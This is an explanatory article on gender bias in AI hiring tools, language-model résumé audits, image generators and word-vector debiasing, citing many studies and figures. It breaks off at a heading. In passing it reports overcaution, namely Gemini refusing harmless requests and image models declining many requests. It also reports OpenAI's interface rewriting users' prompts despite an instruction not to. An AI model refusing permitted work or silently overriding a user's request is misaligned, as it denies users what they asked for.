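An invented example shows why deleting the word "women's" doesn't work. An employer has 1,000 equally good applications from earlier years, 800 from men and 200 from women. Past recruiters accepted 50% of the men and 30% of the women. The employer removes all names and mentions of gender, then trains a system to predict the recruiters' decisions from the remaining words.

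Suppose "women's" appears on 50 of the women's résumés and none of the men's, while "executed" appears on half of the men's and a fifth of the women's. The recruiters ignored both words, so within each gender, applicants who used either one did no better or worse than the rest.

| Résumés | Number | Accepted | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| With "women's" | 50 | 15 | 30% |
| Without "women's" | 950 | 445 | 47% |
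| With "executed" | 440 | 212 | 48% |
| Without "executed" | 560 | 248 | 44% |

Training pushes the system to mark down résumés containing "women's", as with the women's college in the first hiring example. When the employer deletes that word, "executed" still separates accepted from rejected applicants, though by only 4 percentage points.

Weak clues to an applicant's gender add up. Suppose that ten words, none of which refers to gender, follow the same pattern as "executed", each independently of the others, so that a typical man uses five of them and a typical woman two. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a woman wrote the résumé is 3% if it contains five of the words and 63% if it contains two. A system that fitted the old decisions as well as possible would predict a 49% chance of acceptance for the typical man and 37% for the typical woman, reproducing 12 points of the recruiters'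 original 20-point gap.

The employer could delete those ten words too, but a model that recognises 50,000 terms can still use many others. Some of them also describe experience that matters for the job.

A system can pick up such differences even without reading résumés. The company Pymetrics screened applicants for many large employers by having them play online games that measured traits such as willingness to take risks and planning ability. For each job, it trained a model to distinguish the play of at least 50 current employees from that of random people in its database. The model therefore favored people who resembled the existing staff. Rachel Goodman of the American Civil Liberties Union gives the same explanation for Amazon's tool in *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, writing that selecting résumés similar to those in the training data is virtually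 guaranteed to reproduce the make-up of the workforce.

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 4.2 million applications that pymetrics screened between 2018 and 2022. It used a test from American employment guidelines, under which a tool deserves scrutiny if it selects one group at less than four fifths of the rate of the group with the highest rate, and the difference is statistically significant. Across all jobs combined, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which passes the test.

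When the researchers tested each job separately, about 11% of the jobs failed for Black applicants, and 26% of applications from Black applicants had gone to those jobs. A tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs and rarely for finance jobs can look fair on average, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026). The games contained no overt information about race, and pymetrics had tried to remove bias from every model. The study does not identify which features of the games acted as proxies for race. About 60% of applicants had not stated their race, so the true rates may differ.

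### Language models that read résumés

Employers can now use a general language model to judge applicants. Such a model usually hasn't been trained on the employer's past decisions. Its developer trained it first on huge amounts of text, then to follow instructions and avoid offensive answers. Either stage could affect how the model treats women, and audits have found preferences both for and against them.

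An audit published by the University of Washington in 2024 tested three models that rank résumés by their similarity to a job description, much as CLIP ranks pictures for a query. It found a strong preference for men, with the models favouring names associated with women only 11% of the time. They favoured names associated with white people 85% of the time.

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026), the largest comparison of newer chatbots, mostly found the reverse. It tested 13 models for gender bias, using about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs in the United States and fictional applicants for each. Each model was given 48,048 pairs of profiles that were identical except that one had a man's name and the other a woman's. The model had to answer "yes" or "no" to whether the applicant should get a telephone interview.

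GPT-3.5, the only model from 2023, answered yes for only the man in 1,750 pairs and for only the woman in 827, a difference of 1.92 percentage points in favour of men. Ten of the twelve later models favoured women, by 0.18 to 5.80 points, and the other two, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.4 mini, showed no clear difference. The newest model in the audit dates from April 2026, so these results don't cover the strongest models now on sale.

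Other research supports the finding that many chatbots prefer women. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) describes Rozado's test of 22 models and 70 professions, in which nearly all the models preferred women.

In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) gave seven older models, including GPT-4 and three versions of LLaMA 2, 120 real résumés under different names or pronouns. Overall, the models were 14.46% more likely to hire a woman than a man with the same résumé, yet all except GPT-4 and Gemini tended to offer women less money. Mistral had the largest gap in any field, offering women in consulting 89 cents for every dollar it offered men, but across all industries the gap was under 3 cents.

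Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, also found higher salary estimates for men. They made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for every combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. Five models estimated a salary for each version, once in the role of an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert with fairness training. The estimates for male versions were 0.98% to 2.82% higher across all ten combinations of model and role.

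### Why the audits disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of model. *FAIRE* (2025) had several models rank men's and women's résumés, with 1 as the top rank. GPT-4o mini gave women an average rank of 1.25 and men 1.75, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave men 1.11 and women 1.89. Gao and colleagues suspect that developers' further training of models since 2023 first reversed the old preferences and then, in some models, evened them out. In their data, models that favoured Black applicants also tended to favour women, which is consistent with a common cause. But the data included only one model from 2023, and they did not examine how any developer had trained its models.

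Bias also depends on what the model is asked. GPT-4o mini ranked women higher in *FAIRE*, but in the study by Keita and colleagues its salary estimates were on average $899 higher for men. Gerszberg and colleagues suggest that a model may overcompensate when a question obviously risks a biased answer. If so, a model might overcompensate more on a yes-or-no hiring decision than on a salary estimate, though nobody has shown that this explains the difference.

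The wording around the résumé can also change the result. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tested six models and found that assertive language in a job advertisement lowered women's scores, while language about cooperation and relationships partly reversed the penalty. Most of the effect depended on telling the model explicitly which demographic group the applicant belonged to. Keita and colleagues cite earlier research in which simple instructions to be unbiased stopped working once the prompt included realistic context, and the models favoured Black and female candidates by up to 12 percentage points.

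Finally, researchers signal gender in different ways. Gao and colleagues changed only names, but Keita and colleagues also changed titles, pronouns and descriptions. They might describe a woman as an "understanding" professional and a "people manager", and the matching man as "technical" and a "technical lead". To separate the effect of the descriptions from that of the other signals, they took 300 of the résumés and gave some of the men the women's descriptions, and vice versa.

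The masculine descriptions raised the estimated salary in all eight cases (four models, two roles each). A man's name, title and pronouns raised it in four of them, where they accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the gap. The rest came from the descriptions, which act as proxies for gender when men and women tend to describe the same work differently.

None of these audits compares the model with the recruiter it would replace. *Computer says 'no'* (2023) cites a field study in which automated screening with a simple language model reduced the gender gap in interview invitations by almost two thirds compared with human recruiters. A biased tool can therefore still improve on human recruiters, although this one may not be typical.

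### Choosing a better target

The most direct remedy is to stop training on the selectors' decisions and measure what they were supposed to be judging. The *BMJ* editorial gives an example from medicine. Some overseas doctors did not speak English well enough to practise, but rejecting people with foreign names is an inefficient way to find them, and a better language test would do it properly. (At St George's the excuse didn't even apply, since everyone who used the British application form would have had a good command of English.)

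A developer could also train a tool on later results, such as exam marks or sales figures, but these exist only for people who were admitted or hired. If St George's had turned away most women who lacked top grades, it would have had no results for the women it rejected. An employer can fill some of this gap by interviewing a random sample of the people its tool rejects. If the results are performance reviews, the tool would also learn any prejudice of the managers who wrote them.

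From 2 December 2027, Article 10 of the EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems, which include many tools for hiring and university admissions, to examine their training data for biases that could lead to discrimination and to take steps against them. The duty was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed it. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the amendment also widens the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias. Developers need such data because they can't compare groups without knowing who belongs to them. The Commission for Racial Equality had the same difficulty in 1988 and recommended adding a question on racial origin to the application form.

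### Testing with matched applications

Collier's experiment at St George's was an audit with a single matched application, which worked because the penalties were large and the program always gave the same score to the same entries. Detecting smaller biases takes many more pairs. In the audit by Gao and colleagues, GPT-3.5 gave the man and the woman the same answer in about 95% of pairs. An employer would need roughly 1,100 independent pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of that size.

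Because results depend so much on the details, the employer should test the model with the actual job advertisement and instructions, and repeat the test whenever the model, advertisement or instructions change. The pymetrics results are a reason to test each job separately. A test that changes only names would have missed much of the pay gap that Keita and colleagues found.

Comparing matched applications can't show which differences in treatment are fair. If a model recommends higher pay for a "technical lead" than for a "people manager", it may be responding to a real difference between the jobs or to a habit of describing men and women differently. Someone who knows the work has to decide which, ideally before seeing whom each answer favours.

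Gerszberg and colleagues tried to reduce models' bias by adding a line about diversity, equity and inclusion to the prompt, and by asking the models to explain their answers. Neither of these easy changes reliably reduced the bias, and asking for an explanation made the models 15% to 40% less likely to hire anyone.

### Reviewers who follow biased advice

Many employers rely on people to catch a tool's mistakes. In a survey cited by the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems hiring biases study finds* (2025), 80% of organisations using AI in hiring said they never rejected anyone without human review. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested how well such review works.

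The researchers asked 528 Americans to choose candidates for 16 jobs, from nurse practitioner to housekeeper. In each round, a participant had four minutes to read five résumés and pick three people to interview. Two of the candidates were white men and two were equally qualified Black, Asian or Hispanic men. The fifth was unqualified, and the researchers discarded any round in which a participant chose him. In the remaining rounds, participants picked three of the four qualified men, so they always chose two from one group and one from the other.

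Participants first chose without advice, then saw recommendations that they believed came from an AI system but that the researchers had set. Some recommendations were neutral, some had a moderate bias based on tests of real models, and some included candidates from only one racial group. The table shows the results for well-paid jobs.

| Recommendations | Share favouring white men | Participants who favoured white men |
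|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias toward white men | 74% | 75% |
| Moderate bias toward the other group | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias toward white men | 100% | 90% |
| Severe bias toward the other group | 0% | 9% |

Participants reproduced a moderate bias in the recommendations almost exactly and resisted a severe one only slightly. Even people who rated the recommendations as poor were much less likely to favour white men for well-paid jobs after seeing advice that recommended only the other group.

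The experiment covered race among men, so it doesn't show how people would respond to advice that favours one gender. The participants were online volunteers with little at stake, and most had little or no experience of hiring. Professionals may do better, but *Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening* (2024) cites research in which even experienced recruiters who were sceptical of AI sometimes deferred to its inconsistent recommendations.

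Wilson and colleagues also had some participants take an implicit association test before choosing. The test appeared to make them 13% more likely to select candidates who did not fit the stereotype for the job, but no direct comparison between groups was statistically significant, so the benefit is uncertain.

Reviewers may never see the people whom a tool turns down. Pymetrics declined to recommend 42% of applications. Jobs drew an average of 2,404 applications each, so Bommasani and colleagues consider it unlikely that a manager looked at the ones Pymetrics had not recommended. Employers could have reviewers read a sample of the rejected applications and record their own choices before they see any recommendation. In the experiment, people who chose without advice treated both groups about equally. But reading every application this way would take the time the tool was supposed to save.

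## Image generators and the people they draw

An image generator often has to supply a gender that the prompt doesn't specify, whereas an employer can remove gender from a résumé. For example, "a photo of a nurse" leaves gender open, but a realistic picture of a nurse's face usually shows one. Most generators depict men more often than women, by a margin that depends on the model, the exact wording of the prompt, and sometimes words that the company adds without telling the user.

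### How a model fills in the gender

The most common kind of text-to-image model learns to remove noise from pictures. The training program adds random noise to a captioned photograph and has the model estimate that noise from the noisy photograph and the caption. It then adjusts the model to reduce the error. Peña Miranda (2026), in *Sesgos de género y modelos de IA generativa*, describes how the trained system makes a new picture. One part turns the prompt into a list of numbers. A second starts from noise and removes it step by step, guided by those numbers, and a third expands the compressed result into a full-size image.

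The first version of Stable Diffusion, a family of models that anyone can download, learned from 2.3 billion captioned web pictures, according to Hammad and Sowah (2025), in *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models*. If most pictures captioned "engineer" show men, the model will usually produce a man when prompted with "engineer". Caption writers tend to mention gender mainly when the subject is a woman, which may add to the skew. Balestri (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, cites research in which the vision-language model CLIP was more likely to label white and male faces simply "person" than other faces.

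A generator starts from different noise each time, so it could in principle draw women and men in the same proportions as its training pictures. A common technique called guidance works against this. At each step the model makes one estimate with the prompt and one without it, and the program exaggerates the difference:

guided estimate = estimate without prompt + λ × (estimate with prompt − estimate without prompt)

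Developers usually set the guidance strength λ above 1 to make pictures match their prompts better. Suppose that women are half of the people in the training pictures but only 20% of the engineers. The odds that a person is a woman are then 1 to 1 overall and 1 to 4 among engineers. With λ = 2, guidance roughly squares that factor of four, so the odds become 1 to 16 and only about 6% of the generated engineers are women. Real models follow this arithmetic only approximately, but it shows how a generator can amplify a bias even though it doesn't pick the single most likely gender the way a labelling program does.

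### Housework and paid work

*A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) contains the largest count of generated people. The researchers wrote 3,217 prompts about everyday activities, places, objects and jobs. American online workers supplied the 1,405 activities by listing things they had recently done. Each prompt had five versions, beginning with phrases like "a person" or "a colleague", and five open models each drew 40 pictures of every version, 3.2 million in total. Software then discarded pictures with no recognisable gender or with both men and women, leaving 2.3 million.

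The table gives women's share of the pictures for some of the activities, averaged over the models.

| Housework | Women | Work and money | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laundry | 68% | Teaching | 63% |
| Dishes | 66% | Writing | 59% |
| Cleaning the bathroom | 62% | Applying for a job | 46% |
| Vacuuming and other cleaning | 56% | Job interviews | 41% |
| Sweeping the floor | 56% | Regular work | 34% |
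| Mowing the lawn | 15% | Money in general | 24% |

The indoor chores are less lopsided than the stereotype suggests, and for vacuuming the average is close to equal shares. But these models drew more men than women overall, so even 56% women is high for them. It is hard to say whether that exaggerates real life, because no official statistics cover chores as labour statistics cover jobs, and the researchers' main comparison was a 1989 study of household labour.

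The study had American labour statistics for 365 jobs. Depending on the model, the images overstated men's share in 79% to 88% of the jobs where most workers are men, but overstated women's share in only 41% to 63% of the jobs where most workers are women. If the models simply exaggerated every majority, both percentages would be high.

### A tilt toward men

*Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (Contreras, 2025) found the same asymmetry in commercial generators, including GPT Image 1, Imagen 4 and Grok 2. In July and August 2025, Contreras gave each model 75 prompts about people at work, split equally among stereotypically male jobs, stereotypically female jobs and jobs that are neither. The models refused ten requests and produced 965 pictures. Contreras's company makes the software that scored the pictures, but a human rater agreed with it on 135 of 140.

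| Jobs | Men in pictures | Men among US workers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotypically male | 93.0% | 81.1% | +11.9 points |
| Neither | 68.3% | 49.8% | +18.5 points |
| Stereotypically female | 22.5% | 17.0% | +5.5 points |

Contreras concludes that the models amplify stereotypes, and one passage of the paper even reports fewer men than in the workforce for the stereotypically female jobs. The averages show slightly more. All three rows fit a simple formula, in which "odds" means the number of men per woman:

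odds in pictures ≈ 2.1 × (odds among workers)^1.26

The exponent exaggerates whichever gender is in the majority, and the multiplier adds men in every job. The two effects reinforce each other in mostly male jobs and oppose each other in mostly female jobs, where the multiplier's effect is slightly larger. Two adjustable numbers can fit three averages fairly easily, so this is a description, not a tested law. Google's image results for occupations had much the same pattern in 2013.

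An image generator can draw men and women about equally often overall and still stereotype them strongly by job. Runway's Gen-4 drew men in 46.7% of its pictures overall, but in 96% of its pictures of male jobs and 4% of its pictures of female jobs. Amazon's Nova Canvas had nearly the same overall figure, 48.6%, but drew men in 64% of its pictures of male jobs and 37.5% of its pictures of female jobs. Each job figure is based on only about 25 pictures and could be off by up to 20 points, but the difference between the two models is too large to be due to chance.

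### Whether newer models are fairer

In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown (2026) tested four versions of Stable Diffusion on 20 jobs, with 100 pictures per job from each version. Software labelled 77.0% of the people as men for version 1.5, 77.3% for 2.1, 81.0% for SDXL and 70.1% for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. SDXL was the most skewed towards men, and the many people who still use it don't benefit from later improvements.

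The fourth version improved unevenly. It drew more female teachers and social workers than earlier versions did, but 98% of the pilots it drew were men, up from 80–88%. Women make up 9% of American pilots, so the earlier versions had drawn too many female pilots and the new one drew too few. Its results also depended more on how the prompt was worded.

Despite its title, the paper covers models released from 2022 to 2024, plus 100 pictures from the later GPT Image 1. The evidence on more recent models is patchy and mixed. In January 2026 Balestri prompted two commercial models for "a person", "a human being", "an individual" and "someone", 400 times each. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image drew women in 93.7% of its pictures, while GPT Image 1.5 drew men in 70.6%. GPT Image 1.5's results also varied with the wording, with men in 99.2% of the pictures for "a human being" but only 27.5% for "someone".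 Both models drew white people at least 95% of the time.

Three other papers from 2026 include newer models:

- *Generative AI May Reinforce Social Biases in Software Engineering Education* (2026) tested GPT Image 2 and Imagen 4 with 25 prompts, ten pictures each. Pictures of a single person mostly showed men, especially for databases and solo programming, and somewhat less so for designing user interfaces. Since most programmers are men, this doesn't by itself show amplification.
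- *EmergencyBias* (2026) asked seven models for scenes of emergencies. Men predominated both as the person in danger and as the nearest bystander. On a score covering gender, age and skin tone, Gemini 3.1 Flash Image was the least biased at 17.6, and Qwen-Image-2512 the most at 37.1.
- *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026) rated pictures for stereotypes of several kinds, from 0 to 5. GPT Image 2 had the worst score of four models, 3.49, though it followed the prompts almost perfectly. Gemini 3.1 Flash Image had the best, 3.16, but returned no picture for 21% of requests.

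Most of those missing pictures were for prompts about race, religion and professions, so Gemini's score leaves out many of the requests most likely to produce a stereotype. Refusing a request is itself a kind of mitigation. In Contreras's test, Nova Canvas produced no stereotyped picture of a school principal because it refused to produce any picture of one.

In May 2026, Peña Miranda made only 16 pictures with the image functions of ChatGPT 5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Every prompt asked for women scientists, so her study can show how two recent systems draw women, but not how often they draw a woman when the user doesn't ask for one.

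### Why the cleaners are men

Gupta and Brown found that women made up 14%, 20%, 9% and 8% of the cleaners drawn by the four versions of Stable Diffusion, compared with 46% in the American statistics. This is their strangest result, because if generators copy stereotypes, and the stereotypical cleaner is a woman, we would expect more women in the images.

The 46% is a weighted average for two jobs. By the paper's figures, women are 29% of janitors and building cleaners and 89% of maids and housekeeping cleaners. An average of 46% gives the janitors a weight of about 72% (0.72 × 29 + 0.28 × 89 ≈ 46), and other weights could put the reference anywhere between 29% and 89%. The size of the gap therefore means little, but its direction is more reliable because all four versions fall below 29%, the lowest average that any weights could give.

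A bigger worry is that Gupta and Brown's labelling software may have mistaken many women for men. It labelled 40% of SDXL's nurses as men, but when Hammad and Sowah sorted 50 nurses from the same model by eye, all of them were women. It also labelled 42% of the nurses from Stable Diffusion 3 Medium as men, whereas Girrbach and colleagues found about 96% women in nursing jobs across five models, including that one. The software ran with a setting that gives every picture a gender, even when it can't find a face.

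If the software mistook 40% of the women for men, the 9% of SDXL's cleaners that it labelled as women would really be 15% (0.09/0.6), still only about half of 29%. Gupta and Brown also checked the software's labels, and one of them disagreed with it about two of 50 random pictures. With so many misread women, about eight disagreements would have been more likely. The exact percentages for cleaners are doubtful, but the error would have to be much larger for most of SDXL's cleaners to be women. Differences in the prompts presumably explain some of the conflicting results for nurses.

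The models may draw mostly men because they treat "cleaner" as a synonym for "janitor". Three of the five prompts mentioned work or a workplace, which would make this more likely. If so, the result would be ordinary amplification of a male majority, from 71% among real janitors to 80–92% in the pictures.

The same models draw more women when the prompt describes a chore instead of a job. Stable Diffusion 3 Medium made 92% of its cleaners men but mostly drew women when Girrbach and colleagues asked for someone vacuuming. Similarly, across the four models that Hammad and Sowah tested, "a person cooking in the kitchen" was more often a woman and "a chef" more often a man.

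The claim that models copy stereotypes is too simple, though not exactly wrong. Models seem to have learned to associate women with the home and men with paid work, and a paid cleaner fits both associations. Prompting one model for a janitor, a housekeeper, someone cleaning an office and someone cleaning a kitchen would show which association affects the images more. None of these studies included a prompt for a cleaning robot, so it remains unknown whether generators reproduce the feminine domestic robots of press illustrations.

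### What happened to DALL·E 3's prompts

Two studies of OpenAI's DALL·E 3 reached sharply different results. In *The Digital Mirror*, Leppälampi, Hyrynsalmi and Vanhala (2025) compared DALL·E 3 with a rival, Ideogram, in March and April 2024. They chose 85 jobs from Finnish labour statistics and had each generator make four pictures of every job. After they discarded unusable pictures, women made up 153 of the 291 people in Ideogram's pictures (52.6%) but 39 of the 311 in DALL·E 3's (12.5%).

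| Women among Finnish workers | Women in Ideogram's pictures | Women in DALL·E 3's pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Over 90% | 98% | 47% |
| 60–90% | 65% | 9% |
| 40–60% | 48% | 3% |
| 10–40% | 35% | 0% |
| Under 10% | 8% | 2% |

Ideogram's share fell within the real range in every row, so a generator can match a workforce fairly closely. Hammad and Sowah, also in 2024, got the opposite result for DALL·E 3. They made 50 pictures for each of 30 prompts, nearly all job titles, and women were the majority in the pictures for 28 prompts. Women made up 78% of the chief executives, 82% of the surgeons and 73% of the pilots.

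The difference probably comes from how prompts were rewritten before they reached the model. Leppälampi and colleagues used DALL·E 3 through ChatGPT. Hammad and Sowah used it through OpenAI's interface for programmers, which returned the prompt the model had received, and this was never the one they had typed. "A Doctor" became a long description of a South Asian woman in a well-lit clinic, with a stethoscope and an expression of gentle concern. When they added an instruction not to modify the prompt, the system rewrote it anyway, this time describing a Middle Eastern man in his forties. ChatGPT may have rewritten prompts under different instructions, but neither study could check this.

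Rewriting is a cheap form of mitigation because it leaves the model alone. Its effect is also easy to calculate. If the model draws women for a share p of the unaltered prompts, and the rewriter asks for a woman in a share r of them, women's share becomes

r + (1 − r) × p

For a model that never draws a female chief executive, setting r to 31% would match the American statistics that Gupta and Brown use. If the model already draws 96% of nurses as women, the same rule would raise that share to 97%. Because the rule only adds women, it can't correct the images for a job in which the model already draws too many, and no single r will match the workforce in every job. Equal shares are easier to produce, since the rewriter can specify a man or a woman at random every time. DALL·E 3's results match neither the workforce nor equal shares. If the model drew no female chief executives unaided, the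 rewriter would have had to ask for a woman 78% of the time to produce the 78% share in the results.

Other companies may also add context that users don't see. Hammad and Sowah tested Meta's Emu model through WhatsApp. When they used a Pakistani phone number to ask for a politician, 86% of the pictures contained a Pakistani flag. Requests from a Ghanaian number produced Ghanaian flags.

### Gemini's historical pictures

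In February 2024, as Hammad and Sowah recount, users found that Google's chatbot Gemini had drawn Black men as Nazis. It had also drawn America's founding fathers as people of colour, and a woman as pope. The prompts didn't specify race or gender, but their historical subjects implied them. Counting the doctors or pilots in Gemini's pictures by race and gender would not have revealed this problem. On 22 February Google suspended Gemini's ability to make pictures of people.

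The next day Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice-president at Google, gave two causes. The company had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but hadn't allowed for requests where that was plainly wrong. The model had also become more cautious than Google intended and was refusing harmless requests. Sergey Brin, one of Google's founders, later admitted that the company had "messed up" and blamed a lack of thorough testing.

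Raghavan spoke only of tuning and didn't say how it worked, though people often describe the episode as hidden prompt rewriting. Margaret Mitchell, a former co-lead of Google's ethical AI team, suggested at the time that Google might be adding words about ethnicity to prompts or moving pictures of darker-skinned people to the front after the model generated them. Either would explain the soldiers, but rewriting seems more likely because OpenAI was already doing it.

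Elon Musk and many conservative commentators took the pictures as proof that Google had built in a prejudice against white people, and pointed to cases in which Gemini refused to draw white people on request. Mitchell and others who work on AI ethics defended Google's aim of showing more kinds of people but not its method. Mitchell thought the company hadn't worked out what different users would want the pictures for. Someone who needs a picture of a doctor for a leaflet may welcome variety, but someone who asks for a German soldier in 1943 wants historical accuracy.

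Both groups of critics objected to a rule that ignored the request. The refusals are harder to excuse than the historical pictures, because a user who asks for a white couple has already specified the ethnicity. A better rule would add a gender or an ethnicity only when the whole prompt, including its date and place, leaves it open, and would let the user see and remove the addition. Google let users generate pictures of people again that August, with a newer model.

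### Changing the model instead

Developers could also correct the captioned pictures before training. This should work, because Stable Diffusion's gender bias closely follows the make-up of such pictures. But retraining a large generator is expensive, and balancing billions of pictures for gender and occupation would leave proxies for gender unbalanced. It also wouldn't remove the bias that guidance adds.

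Fine-tuning is a cheaper method, in which the developer continues training a finished model on a small, carefully chosen set of pictures, such as equal numbers of women and men in each job. A few thousand pictures can be enough to change what a model produces. Meta trained Emu on 1.1 billion captioned pictures and then fine-tuned it on a few thousand attractive ones so that it would produce attractive pictures. Hammad and Sowah found Emu more balanced than Stable Diffusion, though 98% of its chief executives and 82% of its surgeons were still men. They suspect that Meta chose more diverse data, but Meta hasn't published the details.

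A fine-tuned model doesn't need hidden words added to the prompt, so it receives exactly what the user wrote. But if every example in the small fine-tuning set trains it to vary the people it draws, it can still repeat Gemini's mistake and vary soldiers of 1943 too. To prevent this, the developer would have to include historical pictures as counterexamples. Mistakes are also harder to trace than with a prompt rewriter, because fine-tuning changes millions of numbers, while anyone can read a rewritten prompt. A company can switch off a rewriter in an afternoon, but it can't fix copies of a model that people have already downloaded.

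Users can counter the bias themselves by rewording their prompts. For *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI*, researchers asked Midjourney to depict 67 occupations, once by name ("portrait of a doctor") and once by description ("someone who helps people in hospital"). Men appeared in 82.1% of the first set and 65.7% of the second. The gender of the person shown changed for 15 occupations, and 13 of those changed from a man to a woman, including the firefighter and the astronaut. However, a description may not suggest quite the same job as the name, since nurses also help people in hospital.

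### Women who pose

Asking an image generator for a woman engineer is the surest way to get a picture of one. The request determines how many women appear, but not what they are shown doing. Klassert, Ulges and Fu (2026) found in *BAFIS* that standard bias measures agreed only partly with people's ratings of pictures from five older models, possibly in part because of how the models portray people.

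*The Digital Mirror* found that 73% of the women in generated images smiled, compared with 30% of the men. Even Ideogram, which got the numbers of men and women right, gave wrinkles or grey hair to 45% of the men and 19% of the women. Peña Miranda saw something similar in ChatGPT's first picture of three women scientists, who were young, white and smiling at the camera. The three women Gemini drew were busy with their instruments and more varied in age and ethnicity.

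Chakraborty, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Strike a POSE*, compared how four open models draw men and women. They requested a man and a woman in the same job, changing only the gender word in the prompt and starting both images from the same random noise. A vision-language model then described each picture without mentioning gender, and the researchers compared the descriptions. Men were usually doing the job, while women posed for the camera. This difference appeared only when the prompt named a job, and it was wider for jobs in which women are rare. The better a job paid, the younger the women looked relative to the men.

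A rewriter that adds "woman" to a prompt would therefore often produce a woman posing beside the machine while her male colleague operates it. The researchers found that the model settles the layout of a picture, including what the person is doing, in the first few steps of removing noise. Their remedy changes only those steps. For the first K steps, the program uses

½ × (estimate for "a man working as an engineer" + estimate for "a woman working as an engineer")

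and after that it uses only the estimate for the gender that the user requested. The early average favours a layout that would suit either, and the later steps add the face and hair. If K is too large, the model may draw the wrong gender, so the researchers chose the largest value that kept the requested gender nearly as often as before.

This closed 79% to 97% of the gap in posture, gaze, activity and objects, depending on the model. Those figures don't include smiles or clothing. At least 95% of the pictures still showed the requested gender, and each picture took about 1.2 times as much computing. The method needs no retraining, but it requires control over every step, which users of a commercial service don't have. It works only on prompts that name a gender, so it can't change how many women appear when someone asks for just "an engineer".

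## Language models from which gender was removed

Developers can train a language model to leave gender out when nobody has specified it. Unlike an image generator, such a model can write "the person" or repeat "the nurse". This training may remove the bias or only hide it, because a model's output may not show everything the model encodes, meaning the information that researchers can recover from the numbers inside it. Researchers ran into this problem about a decade ago with much simpler systems, which represent words as lists of numbers.

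### Words as lists of numbers

To build such a list, called a word vector, a program counts which words appear near each other in a large amount of text. It gives each word about 300 numbers and adjusts them so that words used in similar contexts get similar lists. "Nurse" and "physician" end up close together because both often appear near words like "hospital". If "nurse" also shares more contexts with "she" than "physician" does, its list will be more similar to the list for "she", although nobody has labelled either word.

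Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, tested vectors built from 840 billion words of web text. They adapted the implicit association test, replacing people's reaction times with the cosine of the angle between two vectors. The association of a word w with one set of words, A, over another set, B, is

s(w, A, B) = average cosine of w with the words in A − average cosine of w with the words in B

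In one test, the researchers scored eight men's names and eight women's names by how much more strongly each was associated with career words, such as "salary", than with family words, such as "wedding". They subtracted the women's average score from the men's and divided the result by the standard deviation of all 16 scores, which gave 1.81. The highest possible value is about 2, so the names divided almost completely by gender. The researchers found every human association they tested for. Some were harmless, such as the association of flowers with pleasant words more than insects, and others were racist, such as the association of European American names with pleasant words more than African American names.

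Some of the associations were also accurate. Across 50 occupations, the strength of a job's association with women correlated at 0.90 with women's share of the job's American workers in 2015. Problems arise when a program applies such an average to individuals. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) imagine a search for computer science students at a university where two students' web pages differ only in the names John and Mary. Because the vectors place computing terms closer to male names, a search engine that used them would rank John's page higher.

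### Subtracting gender

Bolukbasi and colleagues tried to remove gender associations from word vectors trained on Google News articles. Such vectors can solve analogies by arithmetic, since the difference between "man" and "woman" is similar to the difference between "king" and "queen". The same arithmetic completed "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker", an analogy they used in their paper's title.

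The researchers calculated the difference between the word vectors in each of ten pairs, such as "she" and "he" or "daughter" and "son". The ten differences didn't match exactly, partly because some words have other uses, as "man" does in "oh man!". But a single direction accounted for most of the variation, which they treated as the gender direction, g. The occupations furthest toward "she" included homemaker, nurse and housekeeper, while those furthest toward "he" included maestro, skipper and philosopher.

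Their correction removes the part of a word's vector that lies along g:

corrected w = w − (w · g) g

Calculating w · g means multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding the results. In an invented example where each word has only two numbers, "she" is at (3, 4) and "he" is at (−3, −4). Subtracting "he" from "she" gives (6, 8), which has a length of 10. Dividing by 10 gives a gender direction of (0.6, 0.8), which has a length of 1.

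| Word | Before | w · g | Subtract | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | (7, 1) | 7 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 5 | (3, 4) | (4, −3) |
| Surgeon | (1, −7) | 1 × 0.6 − 7 × 0.8 = −5 | (−3, −4) | (4, −3) |

Before the correction, "nurse" was 5 units from "she" and about 11 from "he". Now both jobs are about 7 units from each pronoun. (The real method then rescales the corrected vectors to the same length. It also adjusts pairs like "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that both are equally close to "babysit", and it leaves words like "queen" alone because they are gendered by definition.)

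The correction seemed to work. Online workers judged 19% of the top 150 analogies for "she" and "he" to be stereotyped before the correction and 6% after it. "He is to doctor as she is to" now produced "physician" instead of "nurse". On standard tests of word meaning, the corrected vectors did about as well as the originals.

### What the subtraction left behind

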